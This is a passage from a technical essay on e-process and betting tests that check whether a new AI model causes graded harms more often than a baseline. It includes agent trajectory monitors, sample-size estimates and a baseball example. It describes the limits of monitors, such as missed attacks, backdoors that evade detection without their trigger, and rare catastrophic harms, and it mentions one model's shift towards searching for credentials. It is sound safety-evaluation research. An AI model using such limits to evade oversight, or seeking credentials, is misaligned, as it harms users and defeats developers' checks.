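The e-process had 14 percentage points less power than the group-sequential design and barely reduced the number of patients needed. It used less than half of its permitted error, partly because its guarantee also covers looks that never took place. The gap in power varied with the size of the effect. With five looks and a rise from 30% to 40%, the e-process had 26.2% power and the group-sequential design had 54.7%. With a rise from 10% to 30%, both exceeded 97%. In the main comparison, lowering the stake λ from 0.31 to 0.10 cut the power of the e-process from about 72% to 12%.

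Sokolova and Sokolov reply that the advantage reverses under continuous monitoring. When they checked after every pair of patients, the e-process had 75% power and the group-sequential design only 10%. This result is weak support for e-processes, because the group-sequential design also gave 4.3% false positives, well above its 2.5% target, and a rule that raises too many false alarms should not lose nearly all its power. The standard large-sample calculation for continuous monitoring gives an O'Brien–Fleming design about 86% power in this setting, almost the same as with 20 looks. The low power in the simulation probably comes from unstable test statistics after the first few patients.

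The stronger argument for anytime-valid tests is that researchers can extend them beyond the original plan. Ly and colleagues point out that a group-sequential design controls errors only up to its planned maximum sample size, and only if researchers follow its stopping rule. If a result is close at that maximum, they cannot simply add data. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain this limit as the result of a choice about how to use the permitted error. They prove that adaptive trial designs, in which researchers can change the plan midway, are formally equivalent to tests that multiply e-values. An adaptive design aims for a final e-value of either 1/α or 0. This uses the whole error allowance and gives high power at the planned end, but multiplying by later e-values cannot raise a value of 0. If an e-process ends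 at 6, below the alarm threshold, the next run can build on that value.

Researchers can also recover much of the lost power when they know the maximum sample size. Koning and van Meer start with any valid test for a fixed sample. After each observation, they calculate the probability that this test will eventually reject the null, given the data so far and assuming the null is true for the remaining observations. Dividing that probability by α gives an e-process that agrees with the original test at the end, so it has the same power there. However, the e-process reaches 1/α only once rejection is certain. In their illustration, the probability stayed above 99.9% after the 77th of 100 observations but did not reach 1 before the last.

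In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) stop the test as soon as a similar probability passes a threshold. They report near-optimal power with substantially less data. In *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, Baas (2026) instead chooses each bet to maximise power by a known final sample size, for trials with a single group of patients and yes-or-no outcomes.

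These methods are harder to apply to harm scores. Koning and van Meer's calculation requires the distribution of future data under the null, but the no-worse null allows many distributions, with unknown rates at every severity level. They can extend the method by taking the lowest result over all these distributions, although they acknowledge that it is not always clear which test to start from for each one. The simple bet on D avoids the problem because its expected value is at most 1 under every distribution the null allows.

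The choice between a group-sequential test and an e-process depends on how the evaluation will run. If a developer has a fixed set of tasks and will check the results a few times on a planned schedule, a group-sequential test is likely to detect a worse model more often. OpenAI's single-batch comparison of past tasks did not need anytime validity. An e-process is more useful when nobody knows how long the evaluation will last, or when the developer will use early results to decide whether to extend it.

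### Monitors that follow a single agent

Researchers also use e-processes to monitor an AI agent during a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a verifier, a model that scores each of the agent's actions. The null hypothesis is that the agent's trajectory, its full sequence of actions on the task, will end in a correct answer. After each action, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing trajectory than in a successful one. It learns to estimate this ratio from earlier trajectories with known outcomes, and stops the agent if the ratio becomes too high.

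Because the ratio is an estimate, it may not be an exact e-process, so an alarm level of 1/α may not control the false alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also set the alarm level from data. They record the highest ratio that each trajectory reaches in a separate set of successful trajectories, and choose a level that few of these ratios exceed. This controls the false alarm rate with high probability if new trajectories resemble the earlier ones. On one data set, stopping unpromising trajectories kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

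*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) tested whether this task needs an e-process. Its simpler monitor raises an alarm the first time a verifier's safety score falls below a single calibrated threshold. On mathematical problems and attempts to provoke harmful answers, this monitor performed about as well as E-valuator and caught failures earlier. The version of E-valuator that used the 1/α threshold exceeded its permitted false alarm rate in some tests with a small Mistral model. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of monitor. The monitors caught almost all the harmful outputs in one data set when they used a verifier trained to spot harmful text as it appears, but fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in another when they used a general-purpose safety filter.

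A trajectory monitor applies its error limit to each trajectory, while a comparison of two models applies it once, to the whole stream of paired scores. At a false alarm rate of 5% per trajectory, a monitor that follows 10,000 successful trajectories may wrongly interrupt about 500 of them. The monitor can stop a harmful action before the agent completes it, but its alarms do not establish whether a new model causes severe harm more often than the baseline.

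## A sequential test of dominance, step by step

The no-worse null is a joint claim about every threshold on the severity scale. On a five-level scale it consists of four inequalities, P(Y > z) ≤ P(X > z) for z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it is false if any of them fails. A gambler who bets at only one threshold could miss a violation at another, such as a rise in critical harm when betting only at z = 0. Arnold and colleagues spread each bet over all the thresholds and, as data come in, move money towards those where the new model looks worse.

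### The bet at one threshold

For one comparison and one threshold z, the gambler's dollar becomes

S(λ, z) = 1 + λ[1(X ≤ z) − 1(Y ≤ z)], with λ between 0 and 1.

The indicator 1(X ≤ z) equals 1 if the baseline's score is at most z and 0 otherwise. The bracket is therefore the D in Sokolova and Sokolov's bet 1 + λD, written using the events that define the CDF.

S is an e-variable because it is never negative and its expected value, 1 + λ[F_X(z) − F_Y(z)], is at most 1 when the new model exceeds z no more often than the baseline.

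Arnold and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Clerico that every e-variable for the inequality at z is at most as large as S(λ, z) for some λ. At a single threshold, the gambler therefore only has to decide how much to stake, because no other kind of bet can do better.

In an invented example with λ = 0.5, each discordant pair against the new model multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each one in its favour halves it. Ten pairs against the new model and one in its favour give 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 = 28.8, which is above the alarm level of 20. With three in its favour, the wealth is 7.2, and there is no alarm. Pairs in which both models or neither exceed the threshold leave the wealth unchanged, so the result is the same whether the discordant pairs came from 200 comparisons or 20,000.

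### Spreading the money over the thresholds

Before each comparison, the gambler divides the current wealth among the thresholds in shares w_t(z) that add up to 1, and chooses a stake λ_t(z) for each. The comparison then multiplies the total wealth by

S_t = Σ w_t(z)S_t(λ_t(z), z) = 1 + Σ w_t(z)λ_t(z)D_t(z),

where the sums run over the thresholds and D_t(z) is the outcome of comparison t at threshold z. If the null is true, every term S_t(λ_t(z), z) has an expected value of at most 1, so their weighted average does too. As long as the weights and stakes are predictable, Arnold and colleagues' first theorem establishes that the running product W_t = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_t is a test supermartingale, so the usual alarm level of 1/α applies.

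One comparison can decide bets at several thresholds. If the baseline's answer is harmless and the new model's answer has high severity (level 3), the gambler wins at z = 0, 1 and 2, and the bet at z = 3 has no effect. With equal weights and λ = 0.5 at every threshold, the gambler's wealth rises by 37.5%. It would rise by 12.5% if the new model's answer had low severity.

Using the same stake at every threshold has a serious flaw, however. A response with score Y exceeds exactly Y of the four thresholds, so the four values of D add up to Y − X. With equal weights and a common stake λ, the factor is

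S_t = 1 + λ(Y_t − X_t)/4.

With equal weights and the same fixed stake at every threshold, the gambler is betting on the difference between the average scores, which defeats the purpose of checking each threshold. In the running example, the new model has the lower average, 0.146 against 0.152, although its rate of critical harm is three times as high. This gambler would lose money in the long run and would probably never raise an alarm, so the stakes need to differ between thresholds.

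### How much to stake

Since the gambler's wealth is a product, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factors. At a given threshold, let p be the probability that only the new model exceeds it and q the probability that only the baseline does. The growth rate, meaning the expected increase in log wealth per comparison, is

g(λ) = p log(1 + λ) + q log(1 − λ).

All other pairs contribute log 1 = 0. The derivative, p/(1 + λ) − q/(1 − λ), is zero when p(1 − λ) = q(1 + λ), which gives the growth-optimal bet

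λ* = (p − q)/(p + q).

The numerator is the difference between the two models' rates of exceeding the threshold, and the denominator is the share of pairs that are discordant. If p is no larger than q, the best stake is zero.

This stake multiplies the wealth by 2p/(p + q) when only the new model exceeds the threshold and by 2q/(p + q) when only the baseline does. Each factor is a likelihood ratio that compares the true split of discordant pairs with an even split, the case within the null that is hardest to rule out.

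Staking too much can turn a good bet into a losing one. If discordant pairs go against the new model two to one, the best stake is 1/3. With a stake above about 0.62, the wealth shrinks in the long run even though the new model is worse.

Nobody knows p and q in advance, so Arnold and colleagues estimate them from past comparisons. Let a(z) be the number of earlier pairs in which only the new model exceeded z, and b(z) the number in which only the baseline did. The estimated stake is

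λ_t(z) = the smaller of 1 − c and max(0, a(z) − b(z))/(a(z) + b(z)),

or zero if there have been no discordant pairs. Here c is a small positive constant. Without this cap, a single discordant pair against the new model would lead the gambler to stake everything on the next one. A loss would then leave nothing to bet with, and no later evidence could raise an alarm.

Even with the cap, the early bets can be too large. With c = 0.1, in the single-threshold example of ten pairs against the new model and one in its favour, the gambler loses 90% of the wealth if the favourable pair comes second. The final value is then 5.1, compared with 28.8 for a fixed stake of 0.5. If the favourable pair comes last, the estimated stakes produce an alarm after only six discordant pairs.

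A simple remedy is to add one imaginary pair of each kind to the counts, which makes the stake max(0, a(z) − b(z))/(a(z) + b(z) + 2). In the unlucky order, the final value would then be 15.5. The false alarm guarantee still holds, because this stake also uses only past data. The choice matters most for severe harms, where an evaluation may produce only a few discordant pairs.

### How to weight the thresholds

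For the weights, Arnold and colleagues adapt a method from online learning, the study of predictions that improve as data arrive. Each weight is proportional to

exp{η[F̂_X(z) − F̂_Y(z)]/ŝ(z)},

where F̂_X and F̂_Y are the CDFs observed so far, ŝ(z) is the estimated standard deviation of the gap between them, and η is a positive constant that the team chooses before the run. The fraction measures how far the new model's excess at z stands out from chance variation. A larger η moves the money faster towards the thresholds where the excess stands out most. The gambler sets a minimum value for ŝ(z) to avoid dividing by zero.

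The table shows these rules applied to the running example, with the two models' scores on a prompt assumed to be independent. The weights are for η = 1 after 1,000 comparisons in which the observed frequencies match the true probabilities.

| Threshold | Only the new model exceeds it (p) | Only the baseline exceeds it (q) | Best stake | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | 7.20% | 9.20% | 0 | 2% |
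| z = 1 | 3.84% | 3.84% | 0 | 9% |
| z = 2 | 1.98% | 0.98% | 0.34 | 54% |
| z = 3 | 0.60% | 0.20% | 0.50 | 35% |

Almost nine-tenths of the wealth is now on the two thresholds where the new model is worse. With these stakes and weights, when the baseline's response is harmless, a critical response from the new model raises the wealth by 36% and a low-severity one leaves it unchanged.

Arnold and colleagues note that on a short, known scale with m levels, adaptive weights can improve on equal weights by at most a constant factor of order log m. The loss from equal weights can be larger than this factor implies, because the gambler divides the money again before every comparison. Suppose the new model is worse only at z = 3, where three-quarters of the discordant pairs go against it. The best stake there is 0.5, but with a quarter of the money at that threshold, the gambler risks only 0.125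 of the total wealth, which then grows less than half as fast.

Another option is to give each threshold a separate account and never move money between them. The average of the four balances is also a valid e-process, because any average of e-processes with fixed weights is one. The account at z = 3 can then grow at its full rate, but only a quarter of its balance counts toward the average. If the other three accounts have lost almost everything, it has to reach about 80 to bring the average to 20.

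### The algorithm

The whole procedure takes five steps.

1. Before the run, choose α, the thresholds, the cap 1 − c and the constant η. Set the wealth W to 1 and all counts to 0.
2. Before each comparison, use the earlier comparisons to compute a stake λ(z) and a weight w(z) for every threshold.
3. Give the next prompt to both models and grade their answers. At each threshold, set D(z) to 1 if only the new model exceeds it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise.
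4. Multiply W by 1 + Σ w(z)λ(z)D(z).
5. If W is at least 1/α, raise an alarm. Otherwise, update the counts and return to step 2.

On a five-level scale, the computation requires only the current wealth, the number of comparisons so far, and the counts a(z) and b(z) at each threshold z, because F̂_X(z) − F̂_Y(z) equals (a(z) − b(z)) divided by the number of comparisons.

### Why a worse model eventually triggers an alarm

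A sequential test has power one if it is certain to reject a false null eventually. Arnold and colleagues' second theorem proves this for their test when the comparisons are i.i.d. and the weights meet one condition. From some point onward, more than a fixed share δ > 0 of the weight must always lie on thresholds where the new model's rate is higher by more than a fixed gap ε > 0. The wealth then grows exponentially in the long run and passes any alarm level.

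The proof starts from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The combined bet therefore grows at least as fast as the weighted average of the growth rates at the individual thresholds. At thresholds where the new model is worse by more than ε, the estimated stakes settle near λ*, or at the cap if λ* is higher, and the growth rate stays above some positive level. The stakes and expected losses both tend towards zero at thresholds where the new model is no worse. As long as the thresholds that violate dominance keep at least a share δ of the weight, their gains eventually outweigh the losses elsewhere.

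Equal weights on a five-level scale always meet the condition. In the running example, a team that bet only at z = 0 and z = 1 would not meet it, and would probably never see an alarm. This mistake is easier to make with continuous scores, such as a toxicity rating between 0 and 1, because they have too many possible thresholds to cover. Arnold and colleagues simulated a case in which all 101 initial thresholds lay where the null's inequalities held. With fixed thresholds, the e-process did not grow. The adaptive versions, which chose new thresholds from the observed scores after 50 comparisons, grew almost as quickly as they did from a good starting range.

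Leaving out a threshold can also be deliberate. With no weight on z = 0, the monitor tests restricted dominance over the remaining thresholds.

The theorem gives the test power one but doesn't bound how long the test takes to detect that the new model is worse. This can take a very long time, especially if the new model is worse only at the top of the severity scale.

### Pairs, dependence and batches

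The false alarm guarantee holds even when the two scores in a pair are dependent, because the average of their difference equals the difference of their averages either way.

The overlap between the two models' failures affects how fast the evidence grows. Suppose the baseline fails, by exceeding a threshold, on 1% of prompts and the new model on 2%. If the new model fails on every prompt where the baseline fails, then p is 1% and q is zero. If the scores are independent, p is 1.98% and q is 0.98%. The difference p − q is one percentage point either way, but in the independent case almost a third of the discordant pairs favour the new model. With the best stake in each case, the logarithm of the wealth grows about four times as fast when the failures overlap. This is a good reason to give both models the same prompts, since they will often fail on the same ones.

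Sometimes pairing is impossible, for example when the two models serve different users. For unpaired data, Arnold and colleagues replace the indicators with averages over a batch of responses from each model:

1 + λ[F̂_X(z) − F̂_Y(z)].

Here F̂_X(z) is the share of the baseline's batch with scores no higher than z, and F̂_Y(z) is the same share of the new model's batch. The two batches may differ in size. The expected value of each share is the true CDF at z, so the earlier proof still applies. As before, the gambler averages over thresholds and multiplies over batches.

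Large batches waste evidence when harms are rare. Suppose each model gives 200 responses, and four from the new model and two from the baseline exceed the threshold. If a team treats them all as a single batch, the difference in exceedance rates is 0.01, so even a stake of λ = 1 multiplies the wealth by only 1.01. If the team instead pairs the responses in order of arrival, and the six severe ones fall in different pairs, a stake of 1/3 on each pair multiplies the wealth by 1.40 overall. This pairing is valid as long as it does not depend on the scores. Teams with unpaired data should keep their batches as small as they can.

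### What an alarm refers to

An alarm from the combined bet means that the new model is worse at one or more thresholds, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out, evaluators can run a separate e-process at each threshold alongside the combined one.

Arnold and colleagues do this for baseball data that have the same form as severity scores. They used 849 pairs of results for batters facing the pitcher Blake Snell, each pair consisting of a batter's first and third turns against him in a game. Results were scored on five levels, from an out to a home run. After 395 pairs, the combined e-process was 17.4. The e-process for home runs, the top threshold, was about 31.6, while the other three gave little evidence. The combined e-process later passed 100, and by then there was also strong evidence that batters reached base more often on their third turn than on their first.

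Picking the largest of four e-processes requires stronger evidence, because any of them could have produced a false alarm. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of naming any threshold wrongly should require that threshold's own e-process to reach 80. By this standard, the evidence on home runs after 395 pairs was suggestive but not enough.

The same approach extends to several categories of harm. A team might grade every response separately for deception, destructive actions, misuse of credentials, privacy violations and dangerous advice, and run one dominance test for each category. The average of the five e-processes, with weights fixed in advance, is an e-process for the hypothesis that the new model is no worse at any threshold in any category. When the average reaches 20, the team can conclude that the new model is worse at one or more thresholds in at least one category. The team can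 name a specific category, with the same 5% limit on error, once that category's own e-process reaches 100.

Separate categories could reveal a shift like GPT-6 Astra's towards searching for credentials. If the team cares most about credentials, it can give that category a weight of 0.4, so that an e-value of 50 there is enough to trigger a combined alarm.

The team should average the e-values for the categories rather than multiply them. An agent that steals a password and then lies about it scores in two categories, and multiplication would treat that one incident as two independent pieces of evidence. Averaging is valid however closely the categories are related.

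Separate tests can miss a shift towards responses that are moderately harmful in several ways at once. Arnold and colleagues sketch an extension that uses a bet on whether the new model's scores jointly fall in a chosen region more often than the baseline's. The region must be an upper set, meaning that making any score worse never moves a response out of it. One example is the set of responses that reach at least medium severity for both deception and destructive actions.

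### Betting on how far scores exceed a threshold

The test can also use the increasing convex order, which compares the models' expected excess over each threshold. Arnold and colleagues replace the yes-or-no indicators with the amount by which each score exceeds z. On a scale from 0 to 4, the building block becomes

1 + λ[(Y − z)₊ − (X − z)₊]/(4 − z), for z = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Dividing by 4 − z keeps the payoff between −1 and 1, so the expression is never negative. Its expected value is at most 1 if the new model's expected excess over z is no higher than the baseline's.

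This version addresses the objection that first-order dominance is too strict. The earlier model that halves the rate of critical harm but gives one extra harmful response per 1,000 has a lower expected excess than the baseline at every z (0.137 against 0.152 at z = 0, and 0.036 against 0.052 at z = 1). The new null is therefore true, and the probability of an alarm is at most α. In the running example, where critical harm triples, the new model has a higher expected excess over z = 1, so a monitor using this version would still eventually raise an alarm.

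The payoffs can now take several values, so there is no simple formula for the best stake. Arnold and colleagues use a universal portfolio, Thomas Cover's 1991 method for dividing money among investments. It averages all possible stakes, giving more weight to those that would have earned more on the data so far. Arnold and colleagues prove that this version also has power one, under similar conditions, for second-order and higher-order dominance. They describe the construction for the increasing convex order as completely analogous.

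### Earlier sequential tests of dominance

In 1968 Darling and Robbins published a test that raises an alarm when the largest gap between two observed CDFs crosses a boundary that shrinks as data accumulate. Their proof requires independent samples, so the two models cannot be given the same prompts, and the boundary does not adjust for how rare the outcomes are. After 1,000 responses from each model, the gap must reach about 12 percentage points to raise an alarm at α = 0.05, far more than any plausible difference in critical harm. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification*, instead put a band around each CDF that holds for all thresholds and all times at once. Evaluators could raise an alarm when the bands separate at any threshold, but Howard and Ramdas's own dominance test required separation at every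 threshold. As Arnold and colleagues point out, that test has no power when the CDFs cross. Researchers turned to betting in 2021. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) constructed e-values for dominance relative to a known uniform distribution, whereas a safety monitor has to compare two unknown distributions. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Game-theoretic Formulations of Sequential Nonparametric One- and Two-Sample Tests*, bet against the hypothesis that two unknown distributions are equal, using past data to learn where they differ most. They outlined an extension to higher-order dominance but removed it from the published version. Arnold and colleagues include a variant of their idea as a special case that puts all the weight on the threshold with the largest gap so far.

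## How many comparisons it takes to detect more severe harm

A test with power one will catch a worse model eventually, but evaluators have to know whether that means a thousand comparisons or a million. They can estimate the number from the growth rate. To raise an alarm, the gambler's log wealth must climb from 0 to log(1/α), which is about 3.0 at α = 0.05. If it climbs by g per comparison on average, the alarm comes after about

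log(1/α)/g comparisons.

At the best stake for a single threshold, λ* = (p − q)/(p + q), the growth rate is

g = p log[2p/(p + q)] + q log[2q/(p + q)] = (p + q) · kl(p/(p + q), 1/2),

where kl(r, 1/2) = r log(2r) + (1 − r) log(2(1 − r)). This last quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability r and a fair coin. It is 0 when r is 1/2 and rises to log 2, or about 0.69, when r is 1. The growth rate is thus the share of pairs that are discordant, multiplied by the average evidence in each discordant pair.

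### Detecting a doubled rate of severe harm

In the running example, 1% of the baseline's responses and 2% of the new model's score at least 3. If the two scores on a prompt are independent, p is 1.98% and q is 0.98%, so the new model has the higher-scoring response in about two-thirds of the discordant pairs. Each discordant pair adds 0.058 to the log wealth on average, so an alarm takes about 51 discordant pairs. Only 2.96% of pairs are discordant, so that requires about 1,740 comparisons.

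Now suppose that both models exceed the threshold together in 0.8% of pairs, because the same prompts tend to elicit severely harmful responses from both. Their overall rates are still 1% and 2%, but p falls to 1.2% and q to 0.2%. Six out of seven discordant pairs now go against the new model, so the monitor needs about 11 discordant pairs, which takes about 760 comparisons. Giving both models the same prompts can more than halve the number of comparisons needed.

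When p and q are close, g is approximately (p − q)²/[2(p + q)]. Halving the difference between the models therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed if the share of discordant pairs stays the same. Lowering the false alarm rate α from 0.05 to 0.01 has a much smaller effect. It raises log(1/α) from 3.0 to 4.6, which increases the 1,740 comparisons to about 2,670.

These figures assume that the team bets at one threshold and knows which one to choose. If it averages four threshold-level e-processes instead, one of them may have to reach 80, which adds at most log 4 (about 1.4) to the required log wealth. The table applies both calculations to several invented cases at α = 0.05.

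| Harm rate, baseline → new model | Discordant pairs, one threshold | Comparisons, one threshold | Comparisons, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical: 1% → 2%, independent | 51 | 1,740 | 2,540 |
| High or critical: 1% → 2%, both fail in 0.8% of pairs | 11 | 760 | 1,110 |
| Critical: 0.2% → 0.6%, independent | 23 | 2,850 | 4,170 |
| Catastrophic: 1 → 3 in 100,000, independent | 23 | 570,000 | 840,000 |

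In the running example, the tripling of critical harm takes more comparisons to detect than the doubling of high and critical harm combined, because so few pairs are discordant at the top threshold.

OpenAI's comparison of 54,218 past coding tasks gives a sense of realistic rates, with 73 flags at level 3 or above for one model and 34 for the other. If the model with 73 had been the new one, and no task had produced a severe flag for both models, a monitor betting at that threshold would have needed about 22,000 tasks to detect the increase. The full set was large enough, but a typical safety benchmark with a few hundred prompts would not be.

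### How accurate the estimate is

For a single threshold, no other valid test can need fewer comparisons on average than this estimate. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a lower limit for i.i.d. data. Any sequential test with power one and a false alarm rate of at most α needs, on average, at least log(1/α) divided by the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution and any distribution in the null. For the hypothesis that the new model is no worse at z, the closest distribution in the null has the same share of discordant pairs but splits them evenly, so the smallest divergence is exactly g. A test of the joint null could in principle need somewhat fewer comparisons, because it can combine evidence from several thresholds.

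The estimate leaves out overshoot, the amount by which the wealth exceeds 20 at the alarm. By Wald's identity, the average log wealth at the alarm equals g times the average number of comparisons when the stake is fixed. The last bet can add at most log[2p/(p + q)] to the log wealth, and this is never more than log 2. Agrawal and colleagues use this argument in a two-outcome example. In the independent case above, the argument gives an average of between about 1,740 and 1,910 comparisons.

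A gambler who has to learn the stake needs more pairs. Agrawal and colleagues show that as the difference between the true distribution and the null shrinks, with α fixed, the required sample generally grows faster than 1/g, by an extra factor of order log log(1/g). That factor grows very slowly, but early mistakes in the stake matter even when the difference is large. By a rough calculation, estimating the stake from past pairs, starting with one imaginary pair of each kind, raises the average number of pairs needed in the independent case from 1,740 to about 2,500, before any division among thresholds.

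The number of comparisons needed also varies widely between runs. Even with the best stake, its standard deviation in this case is about 1,400, and roughly one run in ten takes more than twice the average. A team that budgets for exactly 1,740 comparisons would miss the difference in a substantial share of evaluations.

### Rare catastrophic harms

The last row of the table is the most troubling for safety. The monitor needs about 570,000 pairs, or more than a million graded responses, to detect that a harm has tripled from 1 to 3 in 100,000 responses. At one-tenth of those rates, it needs about 5.7 million pairs.

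Before the alarm, the new model will produce about 17 catastrophic responses on average, and the baseline about 6. In a simulated environment, the main drawback is the expense. With real users, the alarm would come after most of the damage. Even if the baseline never causes the harm, one discordant pair can at most double the gambler's wealth, so an alarm at a wealth of 20 requires at least five catastrophic responses from the new model. A developer should investigate the first one without waiting for an alarm. The monitor is useful for harms common enough to be counted, but for the gravest harms it cannot replace incident investigation or safeguards that prevent the harm.

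Evaluators can reduce the number of pairs needed by using prompts that are more likely to provoke harm. If harder prompts raised both rates a hundredfold, to 0.1% and 0.3%, about 5,700 pairs would be enough. But an alarm would then show only that the new model is worse on those prompts, and it might not be worse in ordinary use. Harder prompts also don't always separate the models better, since an attack that defeats both almost every time produces few discordant pairs.

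Hand-picked test suites are often too small to detect even common failures. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners are often advised to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases that cover edge cases and known failures. Detection is easiest when the baseline never fails where the new model succeeds. Even then, for an alarm to take 50 comparisons on average, the new model must be the only one to fail on about 9% of the cases.

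Another response is to monitor milder harms that might be precursors of the catastrophic one. An agent that often ignores small restrictions may also be more likely to ignore an important one, and small violations are frequent enough to compare. This works only if the mild and severe harms rise together. In the running example they don't, so a team that watched only the lower two thresholds would find nothing wrong. Before relying on a precursor, evaluators need evidence from earlier models that it predicts the severe harm.

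Pairing also helps less than the earlier figures might suggest. Even if the new model failed on every prompt where the baseline fails, detecting the rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000 would still take about 216,000 pairs. Complete overlap is unlikely. When Abhishek and colleagues ranked their eleven models separately on each of 901 prompts, the rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.18 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Because different models do worse on different prompts, the new model will often be worse in some discordant pairs and better in others. Two versions of one model may overlap more than these eleven models did, but evaluators would have to measure that overlap.

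### How the test performs in simulations

Arnold and colleagues compared their e-process with three classical dominance tests, published between 2003 and 2010, that repeatedly resample the data to determine significance. When the null was true and the tests ran continuously, all three exceeded the intended 5% false alarm rate, while the e-process stayed within it. When the null was false, the e-process raised an alarm after 116.7 observations on average, compared with 126.0 for the fastest classical test, whose alarm times also varied more.

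This is a good result for the e-process, because the classical test was no faster even though continuous checking gave it many extra chances to reject. In Sokolova and Sokolov's clinical trial simulations, the e-process had less power than a group-sequential design, which is made for repeated looks. The two findings are consistent, because Arnold and colleagues did not include a group-sequential test of dominance.

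They also compared the e-process with four other sequential tests, which compare the observed CDFs or put bands around them, in 200 simulations of up to 5,000 observations. In one setting, where the two true CDFs coincided over most of the range, the e-process needed an average of 113.0 observations with adaptive weights and 114.5 with equal weights. The best of the other tests, based on CDF bands that Clerico and colleagues published in 2026, needed 387.5, and the remaining three needed between about 1,550 and 3,811.

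The gap narrowed when the CDFs differed everywhere below the maximum score. Equal weights needed the fewest observations, 19.1, while Darling and Robbins's 1968 test needed 29.0 and adaptive weights needed 30.2. The remaining tests needed between 51.7 and 137.8. Adaptive weights were slower than equal weights here because every threshold was already a good one to bet on.

Harm scores are closer to the first setting, since most responses are harmless and any dangerous difference is likely to be in a small part of the distribution. Darling and Robbins's boundary does not adjust for rare outcomes, so their test would need roughly 260,000 responses from each model to detect the rise from 1% to 2% in the running example. That is about a hundred times as many as the average of four e-processes needs.

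Another simulation had only four possible outcomes, like a short severity scale. It paired the scores as unfavourably as possible, with Y much larger than X in half of the pairs and smaller in the other half. The average log wealth still passed 30 within 100 comparisons. Adaptive weights gave no clear advantage over equal ones, as expected on a short scale.

Adaptive thresholds matter more when scores are continuous, as in the simulation with badly placed thresholds. In that simulation, X had a standard normal distribution, and Y had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. When the thresholds started in a good range, between −1 and 1, the log wealth reached 40 after about 750 comparisons. Adaptive thresholds that started between −3 and −1 were almost as fast.

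### The baseball study

Arnold and colleagues' only test on real data uses the record of the baseball pitcher Blake Snell. In the 2020 World Series, Snell's manager took him out of a game before the opposing batters could face him a third time, on the theory that pitchers do worse by then. The decision became notorious after Snell's replacement gave up two decisive runs. Arnold and colleagues asked what a monitor would have shown, using roughly 850 pairs from Snell's regular-season starts between 2016 and 2025.

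The data are structured much like harm scores from an AI evaluation. The outcomes are ordered, but nobody has to decide how many singles equal a home run. Each pair involves the same batter, much as a pair of responses shares a prompt.

The e-process passed 10 after about 300 pairs. At the end of the 2020 regular season, shortly before the manager's decision, it was 17.41 after 395 pairs, just below the alarm level of 20. It exceeded 100 after about 500 pairs, then fell to 57.84 by the end of 2025. A second e-process, which tested whether batters did better on their first turn, gave little evidence that they did.

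The study supports the manager's reasoning but does not settle the argument. It includes only games in which Snell stayed in long enough to face batters a third time, and it treats the pairs as i.i.d. A 2023 analysis by Brill and colleagues adjusted for other influences on performance and found little evidence of a sudden drop on the third turn. Arnold and colleagues also tested nine other successful pitchers. By the end of 2025, Marcus Stroman's e-value was 1,088, Jack Flaherty's had fallen to 12.8 from 107 in 2020, and the other seven were below 10. Someone who examined all ten pitchers and then named one would need an e-value of 200 to keep the chance of a wrong accusation below 5%, and only Stroman's final value is that high.

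Eight hundred pairs provide more evidence in baseball than in a safety evaluation. Batters reach base far more often than a current AI model causes serious harm, so a much larger share of the baseball pairs is discordant.

### Whether anyone has used the method on AI models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied this dominance test to harm scores from AI models. Choe and Arnold, in a 2026 summary of the research for *ERCIM News*, suggest online experiments, public policy and sports analytics as future applications and do not mention AI. The sample sizes above come from the mathematics and from invented or published harm rates, and nobody has checked them in a live evaluation.

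*Deadline-Valid Replay* (Gao) uses a paired betting test to compare ways of running a language model, such as answering at once or sampling several answers, by whether they give a correct answer before a deadline. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to certify one model's average loss, with cheap predicted scores reducing the number of responses that need full grading. This could lower the cost of a large safety evaluation, but it would not make rare harms appear sooner. Chittepu and colleagues compare harm distributions using stochastic dominance, but on a fixed set of test prompts.

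The closest precedent is *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024). It gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a possibly changed one, scores the responses for toxicity between 0 and 1, and bets on the difference. A small neural network trained on earlier batches sets the bets. The null hypothesis is that the two score distributions are the same, or differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. An alarm therefore means that toxicity has changed, possibly for the better.

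The main experiment used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. The false positive rate stayed below 4% for all three models. In a separate experiment on translation quality, the test distinguished two models in nearly all runs after 100 samples.

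These sample sizes are much smaller than those for severe harm because the changes affected a large share of responses. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a trigger. If the prompts don't contain the trigger, p and q are equal at every threshold, and no number of comparisons will reveal the backdoor.

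## Showing that a new model is safer, or worse, at every level

An alarm means that the new model exceeds at least one threshold more often than the baseline. A developer preparing a release usually wants evidence that the new model is safer, which the monitor described so far cannot provide. The table separates the claims people might draw from such a comparison.

| Claim | Meaning | Null hypothesis to reject |
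|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The new model is worse at some threshold | It is no worse at any threshold |
| Dominance of the new model's harms | It is at least as bad at every threshold | It is better at some threshold |
| Clearance | It is safer at every threshold | It is no safer at some threshold |

### What an alarm or its absence leaves open

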